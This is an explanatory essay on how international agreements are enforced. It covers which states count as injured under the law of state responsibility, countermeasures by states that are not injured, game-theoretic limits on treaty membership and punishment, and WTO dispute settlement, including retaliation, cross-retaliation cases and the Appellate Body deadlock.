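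Small changes in agents' instructions can matter as much as the rules. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) tests whether agents, like people, trust bystanders who punish selfishness. They did so only after the researchers gave them personalities and prompted them to consider their partner's past behaviour. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In the common-pool game, eight of eleven models started with contributions close to those of humans, but none finished close to them. Reversing the order in which the instructions listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Anyone who wants software agents to enforce an agreement would therefore have to test the models they plan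 to use with the exact instructions those models will receive.

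## Who counts as injured, and what follows when everyone does

The experimenters decided whom players could punish in these experiments, but international law sets the limits for governments, and writers on that law have long disagreed about them. Hugo Grotius argued in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625) that rulers may punish grave violations of the law of nature even when the victims are not their own subjects. Emer de Vattel rejected this in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He derived the right to punish from the right to protect oneself, so a state could not punish wrongs that did not affect its own rights or safety. He also feared that a wider right would give fanatics an excuse for war. Present law is closer to Vattel's view, except that under certain treaties a serious breach counts as an injury to every other party.

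### Injured states and other states

The main text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that sets out and develops international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as stating rules that bind every state. A treaty can replace these default rules with its own, as the WTO agreements do.

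Any state may protest against a breach or respond with retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that the other side's earlier breach excuses, such as closing an airport to an airline that has a treaty right to land there. The articles clearly give the right to take countermeasures only to injured states.

The restriction matters for models where a bystander punishes by withdrawing cooperation. In the lopsided pair, C deterred A from cheating B by threatening to end its dealings with A. If C has promised those dealings in a treaty, ending them for B's sake is itself a breach unless the law excuses it. Each such promise to the violator therefore reduces the cooperation a bystander can lawfully withhold.

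Whether a state counts as injured depends on the duty that the violator broke, as articles 42 and 48 set out.

| Type of duty | Example | Who counts as injured |
|---|---|---|
| Owed to one state | Protecting a foreign embassy | The state whose embassy it is |
| Owed to a group, but the breach specially affects one member | Not polluting the high seas | A state whose beaches or fisheries suffer |
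| Interdependent: each party performs only because the others do | Disarmament | Every other party |
| Owed to a group or to all states, and the breach specially affects none of them | Respecting the human rights of one's own citizens | No state, though others may demand that the violation stop |

The rule on embassies is in a treaty with many parties, but each host state owes protection to the particular state whose embassy it hosts. Lawyers describe such treaties as bundles of two-party relationships. These treaties resemble the identical pairs, and most of their members are bystanders to any given breach.

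The legal meaning of "injured" is narrower than the everyday one. A coastal state with toxic waste on its beaches qualifies because it suffers more than the other parties to the treaty. If the same pollution spread evenly along every party's coast, no party would suffer more than the others, so there might be no injured state. The International Law Commission accepted that this could happen and thought it highly desirable that some state still be able to claim a remedy.

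Article 48 lets states that are not injured respond to breaches of duties that protect a collective interest of a group of states, and of duties owed to the international community as a whole, such as the bans on aggression and genocide. They may demand that the violator stop, promise not to repeat the breach, and make amends to the victims. The commission cites a 1920s case about the *Wimbledon*, a ship that Germany had refused to let through the Kiel Canal. France sought and won damages because a French national had borne the loss. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration that Germany was in breach.

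Injured states face limits too. Their countermeasures must target only the violator, be proportionate to the injury and be reversible as far as possible. They must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and if it is wrong about the breach, it may itself be liable. When Hungary wrongfully abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted the river, and the International Court of Justice held that this response was disproportionate.

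Countermeasures are also supposed to induce compliance, not to punish. They must end as soon as the violator has stopped and made amends. In the repeated games, by contrast, a penalty deters because the violator expects to lose more than it gained. Full compensation can have the same effect. If a breach saves the violator 1 and causes the victim a loss of 3, compensation leaves the violator 2 worse off, so it has reason to comply if it expects to pay more than a third of the time. But a breach of a disarmament treaty may cause no quantifiable damage. A state that is caught with forbidden missiles and promptly destroys them may owe nothing more, in which case the law of countermeasures gives it little reason to comply in the first place.

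### When every party is injured

Suppose states A, B and C agree to scrap their missiles, and A secretly keeps some. A's missiles may be able to reach only B, but C also gave up its missiles on the understanding that everyone would. The International Law Commission calls duties like this interdependent and gives disarmament and nuclear-free-zone treaties as examples. A breach that radically changes the position of all the other parties injures each of them, even if none can show any damage. For example, if one party to the Antarctic Treaty claimed sovereignty over an unclaimed part of Antarctica, all the others could respond as injured states.

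Under such a treaty, C may therefore take countermeasures without claiming to act for B. The rule that only injured states may respond still applies, but it excludes hardly any state except the violator.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) offers another remedy when a party commits a material breach, by repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the duties are interdependent, any other party may suspend the treaty "with respect to itself", according to the English text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), East Germany's law gazette. That party can then stop performing towards everyone, not just the violator. (The commission describes this as a right to terminate or suspend, but the provision mentions only suspension.) Under a disarmament treaty, C may therefore rearm, which threatens B as well as A.

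The commission wanted to keep the interdependent category narrow. Even under a disarmament treaty, a minor breach may not radically affect the other parties. If a state files a report late or slightly exceeds a limit of several thousand missiles, the others may have only the right to demand compliance. So a violator could try to keep each breach below the level that injures everyone. The commission also notes that people have confused interdependent duties with environmental and human rights duties, which states do not owe on an all-or-nothing basis.

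### Countermeasures by states that are not injured

For other treaties, the law leaves open whether bystanders may take countermeasures. In 2000 the commission provisionally adopted a draft that would have let a state take them at the request and on behalf of an injured state, and let any state take them in response to a serious breach of an essential duty to the international community. The final version, article 54, provides only that the rules on countermeasures do not affect the right of bystanders to take "lawful measures", without specifying which measures are lawful.

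According to the chapter *Third-Party Countermeasures*, the main reason for the retreat was strong opposition from a handful of influential states. China wanted only injured states to have the right and warned that the draft would encourage power politics. Japan also asked the commission to delete the provision. Britain proposed the neutral wording instead, and the United States supported it. Other states were uneasy too. Tanzania called countermeasures in general a threat to small and weak states, and Botswana thought powerful states could abuse the new right. Spain, Chile and Costa Rica were among those that accepted it.

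The commission had looked for precedents and listed six cases between 1978 and 1998. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand adopted trade sanctions against it at Britain's request, which trade agreements would normally have prohibited. In 1986 the United States immediately suspended the landing rights of South African Airways, contrary to a 1947 air agreement. In 1998 Britain initially planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their aviation agreement required, but then ended flights at once. It argued that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice through his worsening human rights record.

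However, governments did not always claim a right to take countermeasures. When the Netherlands suspended a development aid treaty with Suriname in 1982, after a crackdown on the opposition there, it relied instead on a fundamental change of circumstances. The commission concluded that practice was sparse, involved only a few states and did not establish a clear right. Dawidowicz (2017) replies in *Third-Party Countermeasures in State Practice* that there were already far more cases in 2001 than the commission identified, and that the number has kept growing.

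More cases may not settle the matter, because a rule of customary law requires both a general practice and a belief among states that the law permits it. States that impose sanctions rarely say that they are taking countermeasures as uninjured states. They usually present sanctions as foreign policy or rely on a security exception in a treaty. This makes it hard to tell whether they believe the law allows uninjured states to take countermeasures, think their sanctions break no obligation, or would rather not argue the point.

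Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the question more urgent. A 2022 working paper in the Council of the European Union's register distinguishes retorsion from measures that infringe obligations owed to Russia and so need a legal justification. It calls the position of states that are not directly affected "less clear". Western governments froze the reserves of Russia's central bank, but the European Union did not confiscate them and decided in 2024 to use the profits they generated to help Ukraine. Legal doubts may explain this restraint, but so may fear of Russian retaliation or of deterring other investors.

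The United States avoided the problem by claiming that it was itself injured, because it had helped pay for Ukraine's economy and defence. If other states accepted that argument, a bystander could become an injured party by helping the victim, and the distinction between the two would matter much less.

Some governments have explicitly supported countermeasures by bystander states. Estonia did so in 2019, in the context of cyberattacks, and Poland, Ireland, Italy and Costa Rica have done so since. In 2024 the Dutch government endorsed them for serious breaches. France said in 2019 that collective countermeasures were not permitted, and Canada has said it sees too little state practice to support a right to take them in response to cyberattacks. China has noted that states disagree.

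Legal scholars also disagree. Lim and Martínez Mitchell, in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations*, argue that current rules do not exclude collective countermeasures, though they add that many non-Western states did not join the economic measures against Russia, often while condemning the invasion. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) finds growing support for a right to take such countermeasures but not enough evidence that the right exists yet. It also concludes that a state with no legal interest of its own may help an injured state take countermeasures, if the help itself is lawful. Prusskaya (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Third-Party Countermeasures Under the Law of State Responsibility*, still considers the law ambiguous.

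Governments that have stated a position increasingly accept that uninjured states have a right to punish a breach, but most supporters of this right are European, and the states that expect to be targets have not agreed. For now, states drafting a treaty that depends on such punishment should not take the right for granted.

### Ten states with a right to punish

In March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but only a minority of states imposed sanctions. Some of the others preferred negotiation or objected to sanctions on principle, so they weren't necessarily free riding. Still, a legal right to punish a breach does not by itself give a state a reason to do so, even when the breach harms it.

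Suppose each of ten states gives up 4 per period to comply with a treaty, and each state's compliance is worth 1 to every state, including itself. If all ten comply, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. A state that stops complying keeps that 4 but loses the 1 that its own compliance brought it, so it gets 9. The other nine drop from 6 to 5. Suppose also that the law treats all nine as injured and lets each respond as it likes.

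They could threaten to stop complying for good, in which case everyone would get 0. Compliance is then the better choice for each state if

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 9,

which means δ ≥ 1/3. In a larger group the threat is even more powerful. With 100 states and the same costs and benefits, each gets 96 from full compliance and 99 from cheating for one period, so the threshold is only about 0.03.

If a state cheats anyway and the other nine carry out the threat, each of them loses the 6 per period it had under full compliance, even though it would still get 5 by carrying on without the cheater. The right to suspend a treaty after a breach allows states to do this kind of damage.

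A targeted penalty would be less destructive. Suppose one state could give up 5, once, to impose a sanction that brings the cheat back into compliance for good. Each of the nine would then gain 1 in every period from the next one on. At δ = 0.8, that gain is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 today, so no state will give up 5 for it, even though the nine together would gain 36.

If one state had borne the whole loss, it would have gained 36 by paying 5, and it would have punished the cheat without help. When the same harm is spread over nine states, each has the right to punish but not enough reason to do it alone.

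The states could share the loss from punishing, at about 0.56 each, but each would be tempted to leave its share to the others (second-order free riding), and the agreement to share would itself need enforcing. More patience doesn't remove the problem either. At δ = 0.9, renewed compliance is worth 9 to each state, so any one of them would gain 4 by punishing alone but 9 if another state punished first.

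Unequal stakes can help. At δ = 0.8, a state that values the cheat's compliance at 2 per period instead of 1 would gain 8 from restoring it, and would bear the loss of 5 itself. The other eight would benefit without sharing that loss. But they would depend on a single enforcer, which will act only against breaches that harm it enough.

### Why environmental treaties stay small or shallow

Many environmental problems have the structure of this example. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation*, lists catches of migratory tuna, pollution of the Black Sea, the ozone layer, biodiversity and climate change. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had earlier asked how much a treaty could achieve in such cases if no outside party can enforce it. In both of the paper's models, treaties did little to improve matters when many countries shared the resource.

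In one model, countries decide whether to join, members choose what is best for the members as a group, and outsiders do what suits them. For the ten states, a treaty with n members gives each member n − 4 if they comply, so it needs at least five members to be worth having. With six members, each gets 2. If one leaves, the other five still comply because they each get 1 by doing so, and the state that left is better off because it gets 5 instead of 2.

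With five members, each gets 1. If one leaves, the other four would get nothing from complying. If they then stop complying, the state that left also gets 0, so it would have done better to stay.

The treaty therefore settles at five members. Each member gets 1 per period and each of the five outsiders gets 5, for a total of 30. If all ten complied, the total would be 60. With 100 states, the treaty would still have only five members and would achieve 5% of the possible gain.

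The other model is a repeated game, which allows harsher punishments, but Barrett excludes any that all the states would want to renegotiate. That rules out the threat of total collapse, because all ten states would rather return to a payoff of 6 each than stay at 0.

The parties could instead use the punishment that made a two-party agreement safe from renegotiation, in which the cheat must comply for one period while its victims withhold compliance. If all the other members withhold, each nets 1 from the cheat's compliance. If they pardon the cheat and return to full compliance at once, each nets n − 4. With ten members, a pardon gives each of them 6 instead of 1, so they will grant it. With five, each gets 1 either way and has no reason to pardon the cheat. The treaty can again have at most five members, and even then the punishment deters cheating only if their discount factor is at least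 3/4.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, used a linear prisoner's dilemma with many players and found that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. For some problems three countries are too many, while for others 200 are few enough. Suppose that each state's compliance costs it 1.5 and is worth 1 to every state, itself included. Three states would get 1.5 each from full compliance but only 1 while punishing, so they would pardon a cheat. Now suppose that compliance costs 199. If they are patient enough, 200 states can all comply, because a pardon would give each of them no more than the 1 it gets while punishing. The treaty can include everyone only because full compliance leaves each state with a net gain of just 1.

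States can also keep everyone in a treaty by requiring less of each member. Suppose each of the ten states normally does a sixth of what full compliance requires, which gives each 1 per period. A state that cheats must then comply in full for one period while the other nine withhold compliance. Those nine get 1 whether they punish or pardon, so they gain nothing by renegotiating the punishment. All ten take part, but their total gain is only 10 per period, less than the treaty with five members would produce.

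The pattern is similar when costs rise gradually. Consider a model in which 20 rich countries pay poorer ones to conserve species. If conservation is very cheap, donors acting separately already pay for about 98% of what they would choose together. Up to 23 donors could then sustain full cooperation, but they would gain little from it. If conservation costs ten times as much, the gain from cooperating is about 70 times as large, but no more than seven donors can sustain it.

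These results depend on several disputable assumptions, one of which is that all the other members punish together. Suppose instead that only four of the nine withhold while the cheat makes amends, and the other five keep complying. The four then benefit from six states' compliance without complying themselves, so they get 6 each, the same as a pardon would give them. The cheat gets 2 instead of 6, which deters it if δ ≥ 3/4. All ten states can therefore comply in full if a pardon needs the consent of those four. However, the five that keep complying also get only 2. Each would gain 4 from a pardon, and they could pay the four to grant one.

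Governments may also find it harder to renegotiate than this assumes. They may disagree about the terms of a new deal or worry that a pardon will encourage others to cheat. But a pardon doesn't require a new treaty, since the members can just fail to punish. How much renegotiation weakens a treaty probably depends on how visible that failure would be and whether it would make the members' threats in other treaties less believable.

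The models also assume that members can punish a breach only by withholding the cooperation the treaty calls for. A treaty may sustain more cooperation if it adds another penalty, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, but only if members are willing to impose it. The models also treat countries as identical, which leaves out the large state that would punish a breach on its own.

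Treaties with nearly universal membership do not by themselves refute Barrett. Almost every country signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in the early 1990s. They may have signed because it secured real cooperation, or because it required little more than they would have done anyway. Deciding between these explanations requires estimating what each country would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe directly.

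## How trade disputes are enforced

Trade agreements allow retaliatory tariffs, a penalty that many environmental treaties lack and that can target the violator's goods alone. The WTO has a court-like system for handling disputes, but it can only authorize retaliation, which the winning government must then carry out itself.

### From complaint to retaliation

The procedure is set out in the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, which took effect in 1995. The members supervise it together in the Dispute Settlement Body, where each of them has a seat. A case that runs its full course has six stages:

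1. The complaining government asks for consultations. If these don't settle the matter within 60 days, it can ask for a panel.
2. The panel, normally three people, decides whether the disputed measure breaks the rules. It has at most nine months to report.
3. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven people, three of whom hear each case. An appeal should take no more than 90 days.
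4. The members adopt the final report. A loser that can't comply at once gets a "reasonable period" to do so, normally no more than 15 months. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, a panel decides that too.
5. If the loser still hasn't complied, the two sides negotiate over compensation, which is voluntary. After 20 days without a deal, the complainant can ask to suspend concessions, which usually means raising tariffs. If the loser objects to the amount, an arbitrator sets it.
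6. The complainant retaliates until the loser complies or the two sides settle.

If each stage took as long as the rules normally allow, retaliation would begin about 31 months after the complaint. Many cases take longer. Antigua complained about American gambling laws in March 2003 and received permission to retaliate in January 2013. Taylor finds that losing governments have manipulated the rules to avoid complying for long periods, and in some cases permanently.

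### Limits on the penalty

Three articles of the understanding determine who may punish and how severely. Article 3.7 makes retaliation the last resort and allows the complainant to aim it only at the violator. Article 23 forbids members to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules, or to retaliate without permission. Article 22 reserves that permission for a government that has brought the case. A third country with a substantial interest in the matter may make arguments to the panel, but it may not raise tariffs on the victim's behalf. So the WTO can spread news of a breach, as the institution in Maggi's model does, but it doesn't let third countries respond by suspending their own concessions.

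A member can qualify as a complainant fairly easily. Article 3.8 presumes that a breach harms other members, and the violator has to prove otherwise. The United States joined the complaint about the European Communities' banana rules although it exported hardly any bananas. But a complainant's losses matter a great deal when an arbitrator sets the penalty, because article 22.4 requires retaliation to be "equivalent" to the harm the complainant itself suffered.

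Suppose an illegal tariff is worth 10 a year to the government that imposes it and costs each of ten exporting countries 3. Together they lose 30. If only one of them complains, it may take away 3, which leaves the violator 7 ahead. At least four of the ten would have to win their cases and retaliate before the tariff became unprofitable. And because the violator normally has to drop an illegal tariff for everyone, each country would rather leave the litigation to the others. (The example assumes that retaliation costs the violator exactly as much as the tariff cost the complainant. Arbitrators usually compare amounts of trade, which is a rough substitute for either side's loss.)

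The penalty also applies only to the future, so the violator owes nothing for the harm it did before and during the case. *Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) traces this approach to GATT's secretariat, which developed it in the 1950s and 1960s from a handful of early reports.

The lack of back payment weakens deterrence more than the cap does. If an illegal tariff is worth $1 million a month to a government and retaliation would cost it $3 million a month, the government can keep the tariff for 31 months, withdraw it just before retaliation is due, and gain $31 million without paying anything. The threat of retaliation is enough to make the government end the breach, but it gives the government no reason to avoid the breach in the first place.

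Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, adds that a government with a reputation for stalling can gain even more. Its trading partners know that a case will be long and expensive, so they may accept a partial compromise or never complain. Much of the everyday compliance with trade rules must therefore have another cause. Governments may fear, for example, that others will copy a breach or that their own cases will be harder to win later.

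### The loser's veto

The system before 1995 had a more basic weakness, because GATT members decided by consensus and the losing government took part in the decision. According to Bown (2004), *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement*, either side could veto the process at any step. The defending government could block the formation of a panel, the panel's report, or permission to retaliate.

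GATT authorised retaliation only once, in 1952, when it allowed the Netherlands to restrict imports of American wheat flour in response to US dairy quotas. The Netherlands never used the permission. Governments still brought 207 complaints from 1948 to 1989, according to *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993).

In 1995 the members reversed the rule for the main steps in a case. They now create a panel no later than the second meeting where the complainant's request is on the agenda, unless every member present agrees not to. They also adopt reports and authorise retaliation unless every member present agrees not to. The winner would therefore have to agree to block its own case, which, as Reich notes, almost never happens.

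This change removed the losing government's veto but gave no one else a duty or a right to punish. Other decisions, including the appointment of Appellate Body members, still required consensus, so a single government could block them.

### How often members comply

WTO members had filed 615 disputes by the end of 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). A year later the total was 621, of which about 350 had gone to adjudication, according to the WTO Chairs Programme's *WTO dispute settlement mechanism*. A 2026 complaint by Brazil against the United States is numbered 646.

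A WTO brochure puts compliance with rulings at about 90%. Reich estimates about 80%, treating a winner's request for permission to retaliate as a sign that the loser had not complied. From 1995 to 2015, panels or the Appellate Body found at least one violation in 141 disputes, and the winner made such a request in 27 of them, which gives a non-compliance rate of 19%.

This measure can err in both directions. Some winners ask for permission early, to protect their position, and then reach a settlement. Others don't ask although the loser is still in breach, perhaps because they have no retaliation worth threatening. Of the 36 reports from panels that examined compliance up to 2016, 33 found that the loser had not fully complied. Only 21 of those 33 cases also involved a request to retaliate. Some of the other losers may have complied later, but Reich's method counts them as compliant whether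 they did or not. (The 33 out of 36 is not itself a general rate of failure, since complainants usually ask for such a panel only when they already suspect one.)

A high compliance rate in decided cases also leaves out the complaints that governments never made. At the time of Reich's study, the least developed countries were 22% of the membership, but they had requested consultations only once, when Bangladesh complained about Indian duties on batteries, and had never requested a panel. Countries with larger economies tended to bring more complaints, with a rank correlation of 0.68. They also trade more and can better afford lawyers, so smaller countries' fear of being unable to retaliate is only one possible explanation. Poor countries may also fear losing aid. Reich cites research by Zejan and Bartels in which donors tended to reduce aid to countries that had brought trade cases against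 them.

Most requests to retaliate came from a small group. There were 36 requests in 28 disputes up to the end of 2013, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU. In 20 of the disputes, both sides were among Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States. Twenty-four of the 36 requests targeted the United States.

Fewer governments have retaliated, and most of those that did represent large economies. The United States and Canada raised tariffs in 1999 over a European ban on hormone-treated beef, and the United States did the same over bananas. The EU retaliated in 2004 against American tax breaks for exporters. The United States and the EU taxed each other's goods in 2019 and 2020 over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, until they agreed to a truce in 2021. In the Airbus case, arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate by about $7.5 billion a year, which the Third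 World Network described in 2019 as the largest award in the WTO's history. In October 2025, an arbitrator allowed the EU much less, $13.64 million a year, over American duties on Spanish olives (Kanth, 2025, *EU gains right to retaliate to tune of $13.64 million annually*).

The dispute over the Byrd Amendment shows what happens when many injured parties win at once. This American law gave the proceeds of certain import duties to the companies that had asked for the duties. Eight WTO members (Brazil, Canada, Chile, the EU, India, Japan, Korea and Mexico) requested permission to retaliate and received it in 2004, but only Canada, the EU, Japan and Mexico used it. The other four also benefited when Congress repealed the law in 2006. They left the punishing to others, much as the theory of second-order free riding predicts, though their unused permission may have added to the pressure.

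### Whether the power to retaliate matters

Bown tested whether complainants with more power to retaliate got better results. The data cover GATT and WTO disputes that began and ended between 1973 and 1998 and concerned excessive protection against imports. Bown measured success by how much the violator's imports from the complainant grew in the disputed sector, from the year before the dispute to three years after it ended, and measured retaliatory power by the share of the violator's exports that the complainant bought.

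Each additional percentage point of that share went with a 2% to 3% larger increase in imports. Other things being equal, a complainant that bought 12% of the violator's exports could therefore expect an increase roughly 20% to 30% larger than a complainant that bought 2%. The pattern also held for complainants other than the United States, so American power alone doesn't explain it. Bown found only limited evidence that governments gave way because they feared the stigma of ignoring a ruling.

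Imports are an imperfect measure, since they can rise for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Bown would have preferred data on the trade barriers themselves, but these didn't exist for enough countries and years. A major customer may also have influence over the violator besides the threat of retaliation. Most of the cases date from the years when the loser could veto authorised retaliation, so the threat in those cases was presumably to retaliate without permission. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rulings work equally well for all winners.

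The theory behind the test also explains a disadvantage that small countries have beyond the size of their markets. A large country can gain from retaliating because, as in Maggi's model, foreign exporters bear part of its tariff by cutting their prices. A small country buys too little to make them do this.

Permission itself seems to help too. Anesi and Facchini cite two studies which found that governments were less likely to concede to the United States when it threatened them on its own than when it went through GATT or the WTO. The United States would have carried out the punishment in either case. One explanation is that conceding to an illegitimate threat invites more of them. Anesi and Facchini's explanation is that a government acting alone makes excessive demands to look tough, while the prospect of a ruling limits its demands to what the other side can accept. The United States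 may also have acted alone in the cases where it expected the most resistance, which could account for some of the difference.

### Ecuador, Antigua and Brazil

Three developing countries tried to overcome the weakness of their tariffs through cross-retaliation, which means responding to a breach in one area of trade by suspending obligations in another. Article 22.3 treats this as an exception. A complainant should first retaliate in the same sector (all goods count as one sector). If that is not practicable or effective, it can turn to other sectors under the same agreement, such as a different type of service. If that won't work either and the situation is serious enough, it can suspend obligations under another agreement, such as the one that protects patents and copyright.

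| | Ecuador against the European Communities | Antigua against the United States | Brazil against the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Banana import rules | Online gambling | Cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees |
| Consultations requested | 1996 | 2003 | 2002 |
| Retaliation allowed per year | $201.6 million | $21 million | $147.3 million plus a variable amount; $829 million planned for 2010 |
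| Retaliation used | None | None | None, after Brazil had published its list of targets |
| Outcome | New import rules agreed in 2001; tariff cuts agreed in 2009 | No payment by January 2025 | Annual American payments from 2010; final $300 million in 2014 |

Suspending intellectual property rights solves part of the small country's problem, because it makes foreign goods cheaper at home, whereas a tariff makes them more expensive. Local consumers gain, and the foreign companies that lose may have influence with their own government. According to VoxEU, Ecuador's request to retaliate included protected place names, such as those used for French wine and Scotch whisky, while Antigua and Brazil also targeted American trademarks, patents and trade secrets.

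Retaliating by suspending copyrights and patents is difficult. Other countries still protect those rights, so a firm in Antigua that made cheap copies of American films could not lawfully sell them in most of the world. That limits the damage a country with fewer than 100,000 people can do. Someone also has to measure the rights holders' losses to keep the total within the permitted amount. And a country that suspends patents may deter investors.

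Ecuador asked for permission to retaliate by $450 million a year and was allowed $201.6 million. This was the first permission for cross-retaliation in the WTO's history, but Ecuador didn't use it. In 2001 the European Communities agreed with Ecuador and the United States to replace their banana rules, and in 2009 they agreed with Latin American producers to reduce the tariff from €176 to €114 a tonne. Ecuador's threat may have contributed. But by the time of the 2001 agreement, the United States had been retaliating over the same rules since 1999, with permission for $191.4 million a year, so we can't tell from this case what Ecuador would have achieved alone.

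Antigua had to act alone. It asked to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year but was awarded only $21 million. Two of the three arbitrators assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races to foreign firms, so the award was equivalent only to Antigua's losses in that small part of the market. A threat of $21 million was too small to change American gambling policy, whatever form the retaliation took.

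Brazil had a large market, and the arbitrators let it retaliate in services and intellectual property as well as goods once the total passed a threshold linked to its imports from the United States. In March 2010 it listed American goods for $591 million of retaliation and planned another $238 million in intellectual property and services. Within weeks the United States offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers if Brazil held off retaliating. The United States would keep most of its subsidies. The two countries ended the case in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million. Vidigal treats the case as an example of using the threat of retaliation to obtain compensation.

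The settlement did little for cotton growers outside Brazil. Those in Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali faced the same subsidised competition, but the arbitrators had counted only the harm to Brazil when they set the amount of retaliation. Brazil had no duty to bargain for the others, and it accepted money that went only to its own growers. When only one party has the right to punish a breach, the violator can pay that party not to retaliate, then continue harming the others.

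Of the three, Brazil came closest to getting what it wanted because it credibly threatened to retaliate against both goods and intellectual property. Cross-retaliation makes a weak complainant less dependent on the size of its imports, but Antigua's experience suggests that it can't make up for a very small award or market.

### A price or a sanction?

The cotton settlement fits one side of a long debate about the purpose of retaliation. Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes argued in 2002 that governments want the option of breaking a trade promise when keeping it becomes too politically damaging, as long as they make up for the harm. On this view, retaliation sets what a government must give up in order to break a promise. Suppose a tariff is worth 10 to a government and costs an exporting country 6. If the government pays the exporter 6, it is still 4 better off, and the exporter is no worse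 off than before. If the tariff were worth only 4, the government would give it up. A penalty of 12 would deter the breach in both cases, including the first, where it leaves the two countries better off in total.

The trade lawyer John Jackson argued in 1997, and again in 2004, that the losing government in a case is obliged under international law to comply, and cannot choose to offer compensation or accept retaliation instead. The text of the understanding strongly supports this reading. Article 3.7 makes withdrawing the illegal measure the first objective when the parties can't agree on a solution. Under Article 22.1, compensation and retaliation are temporary, and neither is preferred to full compliance. A case also stays on the members' agenda while a government is retaliating, which would be odd if retaliation ended the obligation to comply.

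Schwartz and Sykes can point to the cap on retaliation in reply. A penalty designed to force compliance would be larger than the gain from breaking the rules, but article 22.4 ties it to the harm. Arbitrators have not fully resolved this tension. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that they regard inducing compliance as the general purpose of retaliation but give more weight to restoring the balance between the parties when they set its level.

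Retaliation has serious defects as a price for breach, though. The violator faces no penalty for the years before retaliation begins, and the money it loses afterward doesn't go to the victim. In the example, if the exporter retaliates by 6 and gains nothing, the violator is 4 better off and the exporter 6 worse off than under compliance, a joint loss of 2. Only a payment like the one Brazil received makes the exchange work as the theory requires, and the understanding makes payments voluntary.

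Vidigal's history shows that GATT officials worked out the basic approach decades before the WTO existed, which is another reason to doubt that members designed the cap and the lack of back payment as a careful price schedule. Jackson was probably right that members are legally obliged to comply with rulings. But the penalty is too small and comes too late to enforce that obligation against a government determined to resist, so large members can often treat it as the price of continuing the breach.

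### Appeals to an empty tribunal

Since 2019 a losing government has once again been able to stop a case by appealing. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body as its members' terms ran out. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal, and the last one left in 2020. Governments can still appeal, however, and under article 16.4 the WTO's members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. Trade lawyers call an appeal to the empty body an appeal "into the void". Without an adopted report, the losing government has no deadline to comply and the complainant can't get permission to retaliate.

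Early in 2026, a panel ruled on a Chinese complaint about tax credits in the United States' Inflation Reduction Act, and the United States appealed, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). The EU and Indonesia had both appealed a panel report on steel duties in November 2025.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. This was the group's 102nd such proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), and the United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. An overwhelming majority of members support filling the vacancies, but the decision requires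 consensus, so the United States can block it alone.

Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals in disputes between them to arbitrators under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), a substitute for the Appellate Body. Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding already allows arbitration, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply to the awards. The MPIA restores the full procedure among its participants, but it does not cover disputes with the United States, which has not joined.

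The EU and Brazil have also changed their own laws so that they can retaliate after winning before a panel if the loser appeals into the void and refuses any other way of settling the dispute. Read on its own, article 23 forbids this because the Dispute Settlement Body has not authorized it. In *The Unilateralization of Trade Governance*, Vidigal argues that governments gave up the right to act alone in exchange for compulsory adjudication, so if one of them blocks adjudication, the injured state can fall back on the general law of countermeasures. Either way, these laws let the EU and Brazil retaliate only for breaches that injure them.

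*Things Have Changed* (Bown and Mavroidis, 2024) suggests that the possibility of such appeals discouraged governments from filing complaints in 2022, when they filed only eight. Filings have recovered somewhat since then, and in 2025 they reached their highest level in six years (*2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*, 2026). Governments evidently still find a complaint useful, perhaps because a favourable panel report helps them in negotiations or satisfies their own retaliation laws.

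Members missed their end-of-2024 deadline to restore a fully working dispute settlement system, and by September 2026 no movement had been reported since that December, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In October 2026 they held an information session on reform options, including making panel reports final. That change would again remove the loser's veto but still leave enforcement to the winner.

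### Separate answers to American tariffs

The United States raised its average tariff from 2.4% to about 18% during 2025 (Ossa 2026, *The Multilateral Trading System*). Unlike the gambling laws, these increases directly hurt a large share of WTO members. Many governments could therefore complain of their own injuries, so the WTO's ban on punishment by uninjured members was not the main obstacle to a common response.

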